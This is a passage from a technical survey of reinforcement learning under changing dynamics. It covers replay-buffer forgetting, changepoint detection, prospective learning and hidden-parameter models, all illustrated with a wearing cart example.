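Iten and colleagues extend this theory to continuous states and actions, which robots have. They propose two algorithms, R-OMBRL, which empties the replay buffer every $H$ episodes, and SW-OMBRL, which keeps only the last $w$ episodes. Otherwise, both work the same way. After each episode, they add the new data to the buffer, remove whatever is out of date, refit the dynamics model and improve the policy. They score a policy by its predicted return plus a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, so the robot explores while pursuing its task.

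Let $p$ be the reset period or the window, $N$ the number of episodes and $P_N$ the total change in the dynamics. Leaving out the episode length and logarithmic factors, the dynamic regret is at most of the order

$$N\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_p^3}{p}} \;+\; \gamma_p\, p^{3/2} P_N.$$

$\gamma_p$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn from $p$ episodes, and it grows slowly for many common models. The first term is the reward lost from learning with limited data, and it normally falls as $p$ grows. The second is the reward lost from using outdated data, and it rises with $p$. Choosing the window in the cart example involved the same trade-off.

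The bound requires the model to be a Gaussian process and the true dynamics to belong to the class of smooth functions that this process can represent, with a known limit on their complexity. It also requires Gaussian noise, bounded rewards, and dynamics that stay constant within each episode. The planner must find the policy with the highest score, which is rarely possible in a complicated environment. Most importantly, the total change must grow slowly compared with the number of episodes. Iten and colleagues give the example of $P_N$ growing like the logarithm of $N$. If a robot loses the same amount of strength in every episode, $P_N$ grows in proportion to $N$, and no choice of $p$ lets the bound guarantee that the average loss per episode will shrink.

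They first tested the algorithms on a simulated pendulum with a Gaussian process model. From episode 10 onward, they halved the motor's maximum force. The baseline was SOMBRL, the same kind of optimistic algorithm but trained on all the data collected so far. Averaged over five runs, SOMBRL's regret kept growing at a steady rate after the change, while both forgetting algorithms adapted and recovered their performance.

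For larger tasks, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. The simulated robots' motors weakened exponentially towards a minimum strength, at three different rates. For the half-cheetah and the hopper, two standard simulated runners, the gap between the motors' current and minimum strength halved roughly every 100 to 350 episodes, and the algorithms used a window or reset period of 200 episodes. Both algorithms had clearly less regret than the baseline at all three rates. In further tests, which included a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, the motors stayed at full strength for a while before weakening. All the methods did about equally well before the decline, but the baseline fell behind after it began.

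Iten and colleagues tuned the window separately for each robot, from 20 episodes for the pendulum to 1,200 for a two-legged walker, so the experiments don't show that an operator could choose a good window in advance. In the neural-network simulations, the new algorithms also periodically mixed 20% fresh random values into the parameters of the model and the policy. The baseline apparently lacked this step, so discarding data may not account for the whole improvement.

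Their experiment with a real radio-controlled car better isolates the effect of the resets, because the two methods differed only in the replay buffer. The car had to turn and park at a target. At full throttle, the best way to park was to slide into place. After episode 14, the maximum throttle fell to 25% of its original value over three episodes, which made sliding impossible. By episode 30, the car with resets could park, but the car trained on all the data could not. However, the buffer was reset every 15 episodes, so the first reset came just as the throttle was falling. With a reset every 10 episodes, several episodes of outdated data would have stayed in the buffer until episode 20.

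All of these tests involve motors that weaken and stay weak, which is the case where old data are least useful. Iten and colleagues leave sudden shifts and cyclic changes to future work.

### Detecting a sudden change

A changepoint test avoids discarding data when the environment has not changed. The standard test is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"). *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies it to learned dynamics models.

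Imagine a cart that doesn't wear out gradually. Its $g$ stays at 0.80 until a gear breaks, and then drops to 0.60. After each measurement, the operators calculate how much more likely that measurement would be with a broken gear than with a sound one. The logarithm of this ratio is $L_t$, and they add it to a running total that can't go below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t).$$

With a noise of 0.05, a measurement of 0.80 contributes $-8$ to the total and a measurement of 0.60 contributes $+8$. The total stays near zero while the gear is sound, and the operators raise the alarm when the total passes a threshold. A threshold of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, limits false alarms to about one in 1,000 days on average, and a single measurement of 0.60 is enough to pass it.

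Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If $g$ drops only to 0.75, each measurement adds 0.5 on average, so the alarm takes about 14 days. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the change. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms further but lengthen the delay.

The test can only work after the model has started to make errors. The overview *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) states that accurate detection is only possible in retrospect, and that considerable uncertainty can remain even then. A planner that relies on detection will therefore always run some plans on an outdated model, and if the first of those plans does irreversible damage, detection will come too late to prevent it.

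Small changes that escape detection also tend to do less harm. In one of Alegre and colleagues' experiments, a simulated half-cheetah sometimes had to run against a wind. The algorithm treated the windy and calm conditions as the same because the wind hardly altered the dynamics, and it lost little reward as a result. In another test, conditions changed every 25 steps after an initial training period. The algorithm collected nearly as much reward as an ideal agent that started with the best policy for each set of conditions and detected every change at once. It did so partly because it stored a separate model for each set of conditions and reused that model when the conditions returned, an idea that belongs to the third view.

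### Discarding data after an alarm

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* combines changepoint detection with a DreamerV3 agent. DreamerV3 already calculates a dynamics loss during training, which measures how far the world model's predicted internal state is from the one it computes after the next observation arrives. A sudden change in the environment's dynamics makes this loss rise.

The loss also changes as the agent learns, so a fixed threshold would cause false alarms. The detector therefore compares each reading with the mean and standard deviation of about the last 100 readings. It calculates how many standard deviations the new reading lies above the mean, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a CUSUM total. The alarm goes off when the total passes 8. If the loss jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, each reading adds 2.5 and the fourth one triggers the alarm. The detector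 takes a reading every 100 simulation frames, so the alarm would go off about 400 frames after the jump.

After an alarm, the agent cuts its replay buffer from about 150,000 steps of experience to the most recent 10,000. New experience then pushes out what remains from before the change. The agent keeps its policy and its encoder, the part of the network that converts observations into the internal state. The reasoning is that a heavier load changes how a robot moves but not how its sensor readings correspond to its posture.

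The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker and two sudden changes, a doubling of gravity and a halving of motor strength. They compared three responses: continuing to train on the full buffer, restarting the dynamics model from random values, and discarding old data. The average returns over three runs were as follows.

| Change | Frames after the change | Full buffer | Restarted model | Old data discarded |
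|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

With the full buffer, the walker never recovered. Restarting the model eventually worked, but performance collapsed a second time while the new model learned the dynamics from scratch. Discarding the old data avoided this second collapse. Its advantage over restarting in the later period, 18 to 27 points, is within the variation between runs, so the benefit over restarting is a faster recovery.

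In these comparisons, the experimenter triggered each response at the known moment of the change. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the detector triggered the response instead. It did so 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms beforehand, and the walker recovered just as well. But the evidence covers one task, and all the runs started from the same trained agent. The detector is also designed to ignore slow changes in the loss, and the paper leaves gradual drift like the cart's to future work.

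### When old data are worth keeping

Discarding data can also make an agent worse. When gravity rose by only 50%, the walker with the full buffer recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded its old data reached about 716. Much of the old experience was still accurate enough to be useful.

*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same first author, explains this with a calculation much like the one for the cart's window. Suppose the cart's operators have twenty measurements and know that $g$ dropped suddenly five days ago. They can average only the last five, which are current but few, or all twenty, including 15 that are outdated. With measurement noise of 0.05, using only the last five is better if $g$ dropped by more than about 0.026. For a smaller drop, using all twenty is better because the outdated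 measurements reduce the error from noise by more than the error they introduce.

The experiments compared a buffer that kept everything with a window of the latest 10,000 steps, again mostly on the simulated walker with DreamerV3. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Change in the dynamics | Full buffer | Latest 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 |
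| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 |
| Motor strength alternating | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

The window helped after large permanent changes. It lowered the return by about 200 points when nothing changed, and by about as much when motor strength alternated between full and half every 20,000 frames, because the agent kept discarding data that it would soon need again. In a separate set of runs with permanent changes, the window began to help somewhere between a 40% cut in motor strength, where it lowered the return by 154, and a 50% cut, where it raised the return by 68.

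Discarding data that would be needed again hurt more consistently than discarding outdated data helped. With TD-MPC2, a different model-based algorithm, the window lowered the return by 123 when the changes recurred, but raised it by only 8 after permanent damage, less than the measurement uncertainty.

After a permanent change, emptying the buffer once worked better than continuing to use a short window, with an average return of 425 compared with 288. This was probably because the agent could then accumulate new data without limit. When the changes recurred, even the single reset did much worse than the full buffer, at 312 compared with 487.

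This seems to favour changepoint detection over a fixed window, but an alarm alone isn't enough to decide whether to discard data. The study tested a rule for choosing between buffers that estimated the size of the change from the robot's own movements, along with how well the age of the data separated outdated from current records. In five runs where motor strength was permanently halved, the detector found the change within one episode every time, but the rule chose the better buffer in only three. Over all 24 histories tested, it chose correctly in 19. The rule used complete records of each run, so a robot deciding during the run would have had less information.

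Another option is to keep both recent and older data. *ARROW* (Alyahya, 2026) gives DreamerV3 a short-term buffer for recent experience and a long-term one that preserves a varied sample of earlier tasks. On tasks with little in common, this agent forgot substantially less than agents with ordinary buffers of the same total size. The replay-retention study tested a similar mixture on the walker. It scored 387 after the permanent loss of motor strength and 484 when the loss came and went, matching or beating both of the simpler buffers in each case. With no change, it scored 816, 120 points below the full buffer.

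## Second view: learn how the environment changes and extrapolate

A gardener who measures a seedling at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres on three successive Sundays will expect about 16 on the fourth. She works out the growth rate from her measurements and assumes it will continue. If she used only the latest measurement, she would predict 14.

The cart's operators can do what the gardener does. On the evening of day 20 they fit a straight line to their measurements of $g$ and read off its value for the day of the trip. If they use the last $n$ days, the typical error of the line on day $x$ is

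$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{12\,(x-\bar{x})^2}{n(n^2-1)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the measurement noise of 0.05 and $\bar{x}$ is the middle of the measured period, which is 10.5 when they use all twenty days. The first term under the root is the uncertainty about the height of the line. The second is the uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further $x$ lies from the data. The table assumes that the cart goes on wearing at the same rate.

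| Method | Typical error, day 21 | Typical error, day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 3 days | 0.035 | 0.212 |
| Straight line, last 5 days | 0.052 | 0.349 |
| Straight line, last 10 days | 0.034 | 0.136 |
| Straight line, all 20 days | 0.023 | 0.058 |
| Curve with a squared term, all 20 days | 0.037 | 0.321 |

Older measurements would only add error to the three-day average, but they improve the line, because a slope of 0.01 a day is hard to estimate from five days of noisy data. With all twenty days, the line's typical error for day 40 is 0.058, about a quarter of the average's error. If the operators' estimate is 0.058 too high, a 10-metre trip on day 40 ends 0.88 metres short, compared with 2.59 metres when they used the outdated value of 0.81.

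The curve in the last row does worse on day 40 than the three-day average, even though it can describe this cart perfectly. A straight line is just a curve whose squared term is zero. But twenty measurements are too few to estimate the squared term accurately enough, and even a small error in it causes a prediction error that grows with the square of the distance from the data.

### The theory of prospective learning

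De Silva and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of forecasting. Standard machine learning theory treats every observation as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Their theory models the data as a stochastic process, so the probabilities at each step may depend on the date and on everything that has happened so far.

At each step $s$ the learner receives an input $x_s$ and the correct answer $y_s$. For a world model, the input would be a state and an action, and the answer would be the next state. The learner's sequence of predictors is $h = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$, and a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 measures how wrong each prediction is. The loss of the sequence after time $t$ is its average over the unlimited future:

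$$\bar{\ell}_t(h) = \limsup_{\tau\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+\tau} \ell\big(s,\, h_s(x_s),\, y_s\big).$$

If the running average never settles down, the "limsup" takes the highest level to which it keeps returning. The prospective risk $R_t(h)$ is the expected value of this loss, given the data up to time $t$. The Bayes risk, $R_t^*$, is the lowest prospective risk achievable with those data. It is often above zero because the future is partly random.

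Nobody can minimise a loss on data that don't exist yet, so the learner needs a substitute. De Silva and colleagues use the past. Their method, prospective empirical risk minimization, picks the sequence with the lowest average loss so far:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell\big(s,\, h_s(x_s),\, y_s\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of sequences under consideration. A retrospective learner minimises the same kind of average, but only over predictors that never change.

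The method is easy to implement. An engineer adds time as an input to a neural network, trains the network on past data as usual, and enters a later date to get a prediction for that date. For the cart, the network would take the day, the position and the command, and a planner would set the day to 40 to plan that day's trip.

In most of this theory, predictions don't influence future data. Bai and colleagues, who later extended the theory to agents that act, therefore call the original prospective learning "without control".

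### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem gives three conditions under which the method works. If they hold, then with enough past data, the risk of the chosen sequence comes within any desired distance of the Bayes risk, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

First, the data must come from one of a finite family of processes, such as one process for each of a thousand possible wear rates for the cart. This condition excludes a family that allows every rate between 0 and 0.02, because there are infinitely many of them.

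The set of candidate sequences must also be rich enough. The learner may consider larger sets as data accumulate, and the risk of the best sequence in them must approach the Bayes risk. If the cart wears steadily and the operators consider only constant values of $g$, they will not reach the Bayes risk however much data they collect.

The remaining condition connects the past to the future. For all the candidates at once, the average loss so far must get closer and closer to the loss still to come. (The theorem uses a slightly more cautious score, the highest of several running averages, but De Silva and colleagues say that the plain average changes only the amount of data needed.)

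This is the most demanding of the three. Suppose $g$ keeps falling by 0.01 a day in one schedule, while in another it falls until day 20 and then stays at 0.80. The schedules agree on every day so far, so both have the same past loss on the data, but their future losses differ. If the operators allow such a pair every time they refit, on day 20, day 21 and so on, the past loss can never match the future loss for both schedules in the pair.

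De Silva and colleagues prove that starting with few candidates and adding others slowly can meet this condition. The learner then considers a sequence only after there is enough data to estimate its long-run loss, so it never considers a break that is due tomorrow. The guarantee applies only to the long run and doesn't protect the operators on the day a pattern ends.

The theorem also doesn't give a general figure for how much data is enough. For periodic processes, De Silva and colleagues show that the amount needed grows at most in proportion to the period. A process that repeats every $T$ steps amounts to $T$ separate learning problems, each with one observation per cycle. A year of data from a shop includes 52 Mondays and 52 Tuesdays from which to learn how the two days differ, but only one Christmas.

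No learner can predict every kind of change. In an earlier paper, De Silva and colleagues conjectured that certain sequences of tasks are too complex to learn prospectively, however much data the learner collects. Chance is a simpler obstacle. If someone picks each day's task by rolling a die, a learner can infer only the odds for tomorrow's task from past ones.

### A coin that changes on schedule

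One example from De Silva and colleagues is a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.2 on odd tosses and 0.8 on even ones. Someone who ignores the toss number sees about half heads and half tails. If he always guesses tails, he is wrong on 20% of odd tosses and 80% of even ones, or 50% overall. If he always guesses heads, he is also wrong 50% of the time.

A guesser who uses the toss number says tails on odd tosses and heads on even ones, and is wrong 20% of the time. No one can do better, because the remaining errors come from the coin's randomness.

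A guesser who always repeats the last result is right only 32% of the time, because that is how often two successive tosses agree. Averaging over a longer window with an even number of tosses gives an estimate of about half heads, which is no better than guessing blindly. The coin changes on every toss, so the last result is already out of date, but the one before it came from a toss with the same odds as the next.

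De Silva and colleagues also simulated learners that started with less information. One did not know that the two probabilities add up to 1, and another had to use a statistical test to find out whether the coin changed at all. Both also ended up at 20%, but they needed more tosses.

### The limited reach of a known law

In the coin example, the learner can predict the coin's bias on toss 1,000,000 as accurately as on the next toss. Other processes follow an equally fixed law, but knowing it helps the learner predict only a short way ahead.

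Suppose a ferry crosses a river each night with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. We know these odds exactly and where the ferry is this evening. The best forecast is that it will be on the other bank tomorrow, back on this one the day after, and so on.

Let $e_k$ be the probability that this forecast is wrong after $k$ nights. A wrong forecast stays wrong if the ferry crosses, and a correct one becomes wrong if it doesn't. Therefore

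$$e_{k+1} = 0.9\,e_k + 0.1\,(1-e_k) = 0.1 + 0.8\,e_k .$$

Since $e_0 = 0$, the solution is

$$e_k = \frac{1 - 0.8^k}{2}.$$

| Nights ahead | Probability that the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.49 |

After about ten nights, the forecast is hardly better than a coin toss. Nearly all nights in an unlimited future come after that point, so the Bayes risk averaged over that future is 0.5, the same as for someone who knows nothing about the ferry.

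De Silva and colleagues suggest discounting the future in cases like this. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, each night counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. For $\gamma = 0.9$, tomorrow has 10% of the total weight, the next night 9%, and so on. The best possible risk is then

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\,\frac{1-0.8^k}{2} \;=\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{(1-\gamma)\times 0.8}{2\,(1-0.8\gamma)} \;=\; 0.5 - \frac{0.08}{0.56} \;\approx\; 0.357 .$$

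Both calculations use the same forecasts, with the same accuracy on any given night. They differ only in how they weight the nights, and the figure of 0.357 is lower because it gives more weight to the nights we can predict.

A planner therefore needs to know the risk at the forecast lead that the plan requires. Even someone who knows the law of change perfectly can rely on the forecast for a ferry crossing tomorrow but not for one three weeks from now. The cart is easier to forecast because its wear has no randomness. The operators' only difficulty is estimating the slope from noisy measurements.

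### Experiments with predictable change

De Silva and colleagues tested the method on streams of labelled examples in which the correct label for an input changes on a schedule. In the simplest stream, each input is a number between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The correct label is the number's sign for 20 steps and the opposite sign for the next 20, and then the pattern repeats.

Two other streams used standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Both collections have ten classes, which appeared in four tasks of ten steps each.

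| Steps in the cycle | Classes shown | Labels | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0.80 |
| 11–20 | 4–7 | 1–4 | 0.75 |
| 21–30 | 6–9 | 1–4 | 0.75 |
| 31–40 | 8–10 | 1–3 | 0.67 |

So an image of class 4 has the label 4 in the first ten steps and 1 in the next ten. Random guessing gives an average error of 0.742 on the image streams and 0.5 on the stream of numbers.

The experiments compared prospective learning with three methods that don't take time as an input:

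- Follow-the-Leader, which trains on all the data so far
- online gradient descent, which adjusts the network at every step using the last eight examples
- Bayesian gradient descent, a method for learning a series of tasks without being told when they change.

De Silva and colleagues trained each learner on the data up to some time $t$ and measured its error on the rest of the stream, which ran to 50,000 steps for the images. They repeated this for many values of $t$ and with five random seeds.

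On the stream of numbers, the prospective learner's error fell to zero as it received more data. On both image streams, its error dropped steeply and approached the Bayes risk. The other three methods did far worse in every case.

Those three faced a harder test in this comparison than they would in everyday use. Each produces one predictor at time $t$, and the experimenters scored that predictor, without updating it, on the entire future, up to tens of thousands of steps. In practice, the online methods would have kept learning.

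The design also largely determines the outcome. On the stream of numbers, the labels are reversed half the time, so every frozen predictor has an error of 50%. On the image streams, six of the ten classes change their label between tasks. If the classes within a task are equally common, even a frozen predictor that recognised every image would be wrong about 35% of the time. The experiments do show that an ordinary neural network can find a schedule from examples and extend it over thousands of steps, which wasn't guaranteed.

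An experiment in the earlier paper by De Silva and colleagues gives some idea of what continued learning would achieve. Two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 500 steps. An online learner's error jumped at each switch, then slowly fell as the learner replaced the old task with the new one. It had time to recover within 500 steps, but if the task changed every 10 steps, it would spend much more of its time recovering.

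De Silva and colleagues consider the objection that a learner may need only a good forecast for the next day if it can refit every day and its predictions don't affect what happens. They answer that a learner scored only on its current loss doesn't have to represent how the data change, while one scored on the whole future has to learn every pattern in the change, including the minor ones. They accept that the two aims are similar when the data change slowly. The cart is an example, since the straight line reduces the typical error for a trip on the following day only from 0.035 to 0.023.

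### When the clock is only part of the answer

In another set of streams, the order of the tasks was partly random. The four tasks formed two pairs, and the active pair changed every ten steps. Within a pair, the task switched at random, following a chain like the ferry's. The prospective learner again approached the Bayes risk, while the methods that didn't take time as an input did not.

Two further experiments show how much the results depend on the schedule. Both used two tasks and a chain that stayed on the same task with probability 0.1, as the ferry does. In one, the chain returned to the first task every ten steps, and the prospective learner approached the Bayes risk while Follow-the-Leader didn't. When the two tasks have opposite labels, that risk averages about 0.28 by the ferry formula, however far ahead the prediction is. This is because the task is known for certain at each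 return, and a learner that has the time as an input can work out how many steps have passed since the last one.

Without the returns, the prospective learner did no better than Follow-the-Leader. This was expected for the average over the unlimited future, where the best possible error is 0.5. But the prospective learner also did no better with a discount factor of 0.95, where the same formula gives a best possible risk of 0.417. To reach that risk, a learner has to know which task is active now, and it can't work that out from the date alone. In the third view, the learner infers the current condition from recent observations.

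De Silva and colleagues chose these streams because they are predictable. They explain that tasks in the usual continual learning benchmarks don't follow a pattern, so prospective learning would be meaningless there. They also say it is not yet known in which real applications their approach will do better than ordinary learning.

### Time embeddings as assumptions about the future

A network doesn't usually receive the time as a plain number. It receives a time embedding, a set of functions of the time. De Silva and colleagues used 25 sine waves and 25 cosine waves:

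$$\varphi(t) = \big(\sin(\pi t/i),\; \cos(\pi t/i)\big), \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots, 25.$$

These waves repeat every 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. The scheduled streams of numbers and images all had a cycle of 40 steps, which happens to match one of the waves in the embedding. No wave repeats every 70 steps, so the network would have to construct a cycle of that length from the waves it has.

The form of the embedding and where it entered the network both made a large difference. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, commonly use a set of waves to mark each word's position. When De Silva and colleagues tried those waves on the MNIST streams, the learner did poorly because many of the waves hardly changed over the stream. With CIFAR-10, attaching the embedding to the image raised the error by almost 0.2, compared with adding it after the layers that process the image.

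*Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, the 2025 follow-up by Bai and colleagues, compared the wave embedding with one made of powers of the time, $(t, t^2, t^3, \dots, t^d)$, on two streams. The periodic stream switched between two opposite labellings every ten steps. In the linear stream, the inputs formed two groups on either side of a centre that moved steadily upwards, and each input's label depended on its group. Any fixed dividing line between the groups eventually fails, because both groups move past it.

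The powers gave the best results on the linear stream and the waves on the periodic one. The learner with powers failed on the periodic stream because a polynomial eventually rises or falls without turning back, so it can't keep following a process that repeats.

The same problem would affect the cart in reverse. If the operators describe the date only by waves that repeat every 40 days, their model will predict the same $g$ for day 41 as for day 1, about 0.99, when the true value on day 41 is 0.59.

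Past data may not be enough to show which embedding is right. Consider a straight line through the cart's true values and a slow wave with a period of 80 days:

$$g_n = 0.895 - 0.127\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(n-10.5)}{80}\right).$$

Between day 1 and day 20, the wave and the line are never more than 0.009 apart. The measurement noise is 0.05, so the operators have almost no chance of telling them apart. For day 40, however, the line gives 0.60 and the wave gives 0.80.

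Choosing an embedding therefore means making an assumption about the future. Choosing waves means assuming that the past will repeat, and choosing powers means assuming that a trend will continue. Sometimes there is a good reason for the choice that doesn't come from the data. The operators have a reason to prefer the line, apart from their twenty measurements, because they know that motors wear out and don't repair themselves.

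Other results in the follow-up suggest that the method is practical. The learner still worked when the number of examples at each step varied at random and was sometimes zero. A version based on decision trees learned faster than the neural network. Bai and colleagues also trained a network that used each example once and then discarded it. With repeated training, about 250 examples were enough on the periodic stream, and this network needed nearly ten times as many to reach the same accuracy.

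### Extrapolating the model's parameters

One can also fit a separate model to each past period and study how the parameters change from one period to the next, instead of adding time as an input. This is common in temporal domain generalization, where the goal is to train on successive past periods and perform well in a later one.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, set out the problem in general form. Let $\theta^*(t)$ be the best parameters for the conditions at time $t$. Nobody observes them directly. Fitting a model to the data of period $t_i$ gives an estimate

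$$\bar{\theta}_{t_i} = \theta^*(t_i) + \epsilon(t_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data and local accidents. The learner has to find the path behind these noisy points and extend it to a future time. The cart has only one parameter, $g$. Its daily measurements are the noisy points, and the straight line is the path.

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, so it isn't obvious that they should follow a smooth path. Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Domain Generalization*, argue that they do if the environment changes smoothly. The outputs of the best model must then change smoothly too. Let $f$ be the rate at which those outputs change, and let the matrix $J$ record how much each output responds to each parameter. When time is the only thing that varies, their result reduces to

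$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = J(\theta)^{+} f ,$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$, which converts a change in outputs back into a change in parameters. For the cart, take a command of 2 units. The predicted move shrinks by 0.02 metres a day, and it changes by 2 metres for each unit of $g$, so $g$ changes by −0.02 / 2 = −0.01 a day.

One weakness of this argument is that networks with quite different parameters can give the same outputs. If engineers train a separate network for each period, the parameters may jump between periods even though the environment has barely changed. Methods of this kind therefore jointly fit the models for all the periods and the path the parameters take between them.

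DRAIN, from *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022), uses a recurrent network, which goes through the past periods in order, carries a summary forward, and produces the parameters for the next period. To forecast several periods ahead, such a method has to use its own forecasts as input, so errors accumulate much as they do when a world model simulates many steps. Yu and colleagues add that methods with a fixed step between periods have trouble if the periods are unevenly spaced.

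Koodos, from *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (2024), treats the parameters as a system that changes continuously, so it doesn't need fixed steps. A differential equation gives their rate of change at each moment, and solving it gives the parameters at any chosen time. Koodos also learns a Koopman operator, which describes a complicated change in new coordinates that make it simple. For example, when a quantity is squared at every step, going from 3 to 9 to 81, its logarithm just doubles each time.

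In suitable coordinates, the path becomes a sum of components called modes. Each mode grows or decays at a constant rate and may also oscillate. A motor that weakens exponentially towards a minimum strength, like those in Iten and colleagues' simulations, needs only two modes, one constant and one decaying.

The choice of which modes to allow is again an assumption about the future. According to Yu and colleagues, the constraint used in Koodos permits only oscillations that never fade. Their method also allows decay, but discourages growth because a growing mode can take the forecast to absurd values. It extrapolates the slow, lasting modes and holds the fast or short-lived ones at their last observed value, since these probably reflect noise or passing events.

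Yu and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of such a forecast. If none of the modes grows, the error in the part that they extrapolate is at most

$$\varepsilon_b + B\,\varepsilon_\lambda\,\Delta ,$$

where $\varepsilon_b$ is the error in the modes at the last observation, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ is the total error in their rates, $B$ is a limit on their size and $\Delta$ is the forecast lead. If some modes do grow, the bound increases exponentially with the lead.

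The cart's straight line has the same structure. With twenty measurements, the standard error of its slope is about 0.0019 a day, roughly a fifth of the true slope. That adds only 0.0019 to the uncertainty for day 21, but 0.039 for day 40. The operators can reduce the slope's error by measuring for longer before forecasting, provided the cart keeps wearing in the same way.

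## Third view: treat the change as a hidden state and infer it

So far the cart's state has contained only its position, and its rule has changed every day. Suppose the state also includes $g$, the cart's response to commands. Two equations then describe the worn cart on every day:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + g_n\,u_t, \qquad g_{n+1} = g_n - 0.01.$$

The first applies to each move on day $n$, and the second applies overnight. Both stay the same as long as the motor wears at this rate, so the enlarged environment is stationary even though the cart gets weaker.

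*Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) applies this argument to environments whose rules change from one episode to the next. If the agent knew the parameters behind each episode's rules, it could add them to the state and solve the resulting ordinary Markov decision process with standard algorithms. Since it doesn't know them, it has to infer them from recent experience.

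Inference can be much faster than refitting. A driver who already knows how cars behave on dry and icy roads can tell from a second of sliding that he is on ice. A model fitted to a window of recent data would have to wait for the window to fill with data from the icy road.

Sometimes the cause of the change is visible. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated agent in a world with two patches of apples. The reward for staying in a patch starts at 30 per step and falls by about 1% a step, to 11 after 100 steps. The patch darkens as its reward falls, so one fixed model that uses the colour can predict the decline. Motor wear usually has no visible sign, so the operators have to infer it from how the cart moves.

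### Hidden parameters

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations instead of seeing the true state. An observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and update it after each observation. Planning with beliefs is hard when there are many possible states.

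*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) defines an easier case. The agent sees the state $s$ but not $\theta$, a short list of numbers such as the length of a bat or the amount of liquid in a cup. The dynamics are $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$, the probability of the next state $s'$ given the state, the action $a$ and the hidden parameters. Each task starts with a new $\theta$ drawn from a fixed distribution. The paper adds two assumptions that a general POMDP doesn't need: the task is an ordinary Markov decision process for any given $\theta$, and $\theta$ stays the same until the task ends.

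One test of the idea used a simulated cart that balances a pole. The hidden-parameter model learned from seven combinations of pole mass and length, then received 50 data points from each combination in a larger set. Its squared error in predicting changes in the pole's rotation speed was about a sixth of that of a single model that used all the earlier data and ignored the differences between poles, though the two models' total error was almost the same. A model that used only the 50 new points had about 30 times the total error. Better predictions wouldn't have changed the right action in this task, because the cart should move left under a pole that is falling left, whatever the pole's mass.

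The assumption that $\theta$ is fixed fails for the worn cart. An agent that makes this assumption in effect averages all its measurements and becomes confident in a wrong estimate, as the operators did with their twenty-day average of $g$. Later work relaxes the assumption. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the hidden parameter its own transition rule, and *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) looks for changes in it during an episode.

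### A cart with two known loads

Suppose the cart now carries one of two loads and has a new motor that doesn't wear. The cart's $g$ is 0.80 with the light load and 0.60 with the heavy one. The operators know both values but can't see which load is on board. The measurement noise is still 0.05.

One morning they measure 0.62. This is 0.4 standard deviations from the value for the heavy load and 3.6 from the value for the light one, so the measurement favours the heavy load by

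$$\exp\!\left(\frac{3.6^2 - 0.4^2}{2}\right) = e^{6.4} \approx 600$$

to 1. If both loads are equally common, the probability of the heavy load is about 99.8% after a single measurement. An average over three days, two of them with the light load, would give about 0.74.

Now suppose the motor does wear, and the true value of $g$ with the heavy load has fallen to 0.45. The operators measure 0.45, which is 3 standard deviations from the known value for the heavy load, 0.60, and 7 from the other known value. The odds in favour of the heavy load are $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to 1. The operators conclude that $g$ is 0.60 and send 16.67 units for a 10-metre trip, but the cart travels 7.5 metres. Further measurements of 0.45 would make them more certain that $g$ is 0.60.

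The calculation compares the conditions on the list with each other, so it can't show that none of them fits. The operators can add an unknown condition to the list. Suppose they give it a prior probability of 1% and assume that $g$ could be anything between 0 and 1 under that condition. One measurement of 0.45 raises the probability of the unknown condition to 19%, and a second raises it to 94%.

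*A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models* (2022) builds this into a learning agent without fixing the number of conditions in advance. It uses a "Chinese restaurant process", in which each new task either joins an existing group, with larger groups more likely, or starts a new one. The agent is therefore not forced to choose between two loads. But a new group starts with little data of its own, and the agent still has to learn how to act in it.

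### Learning what to infer

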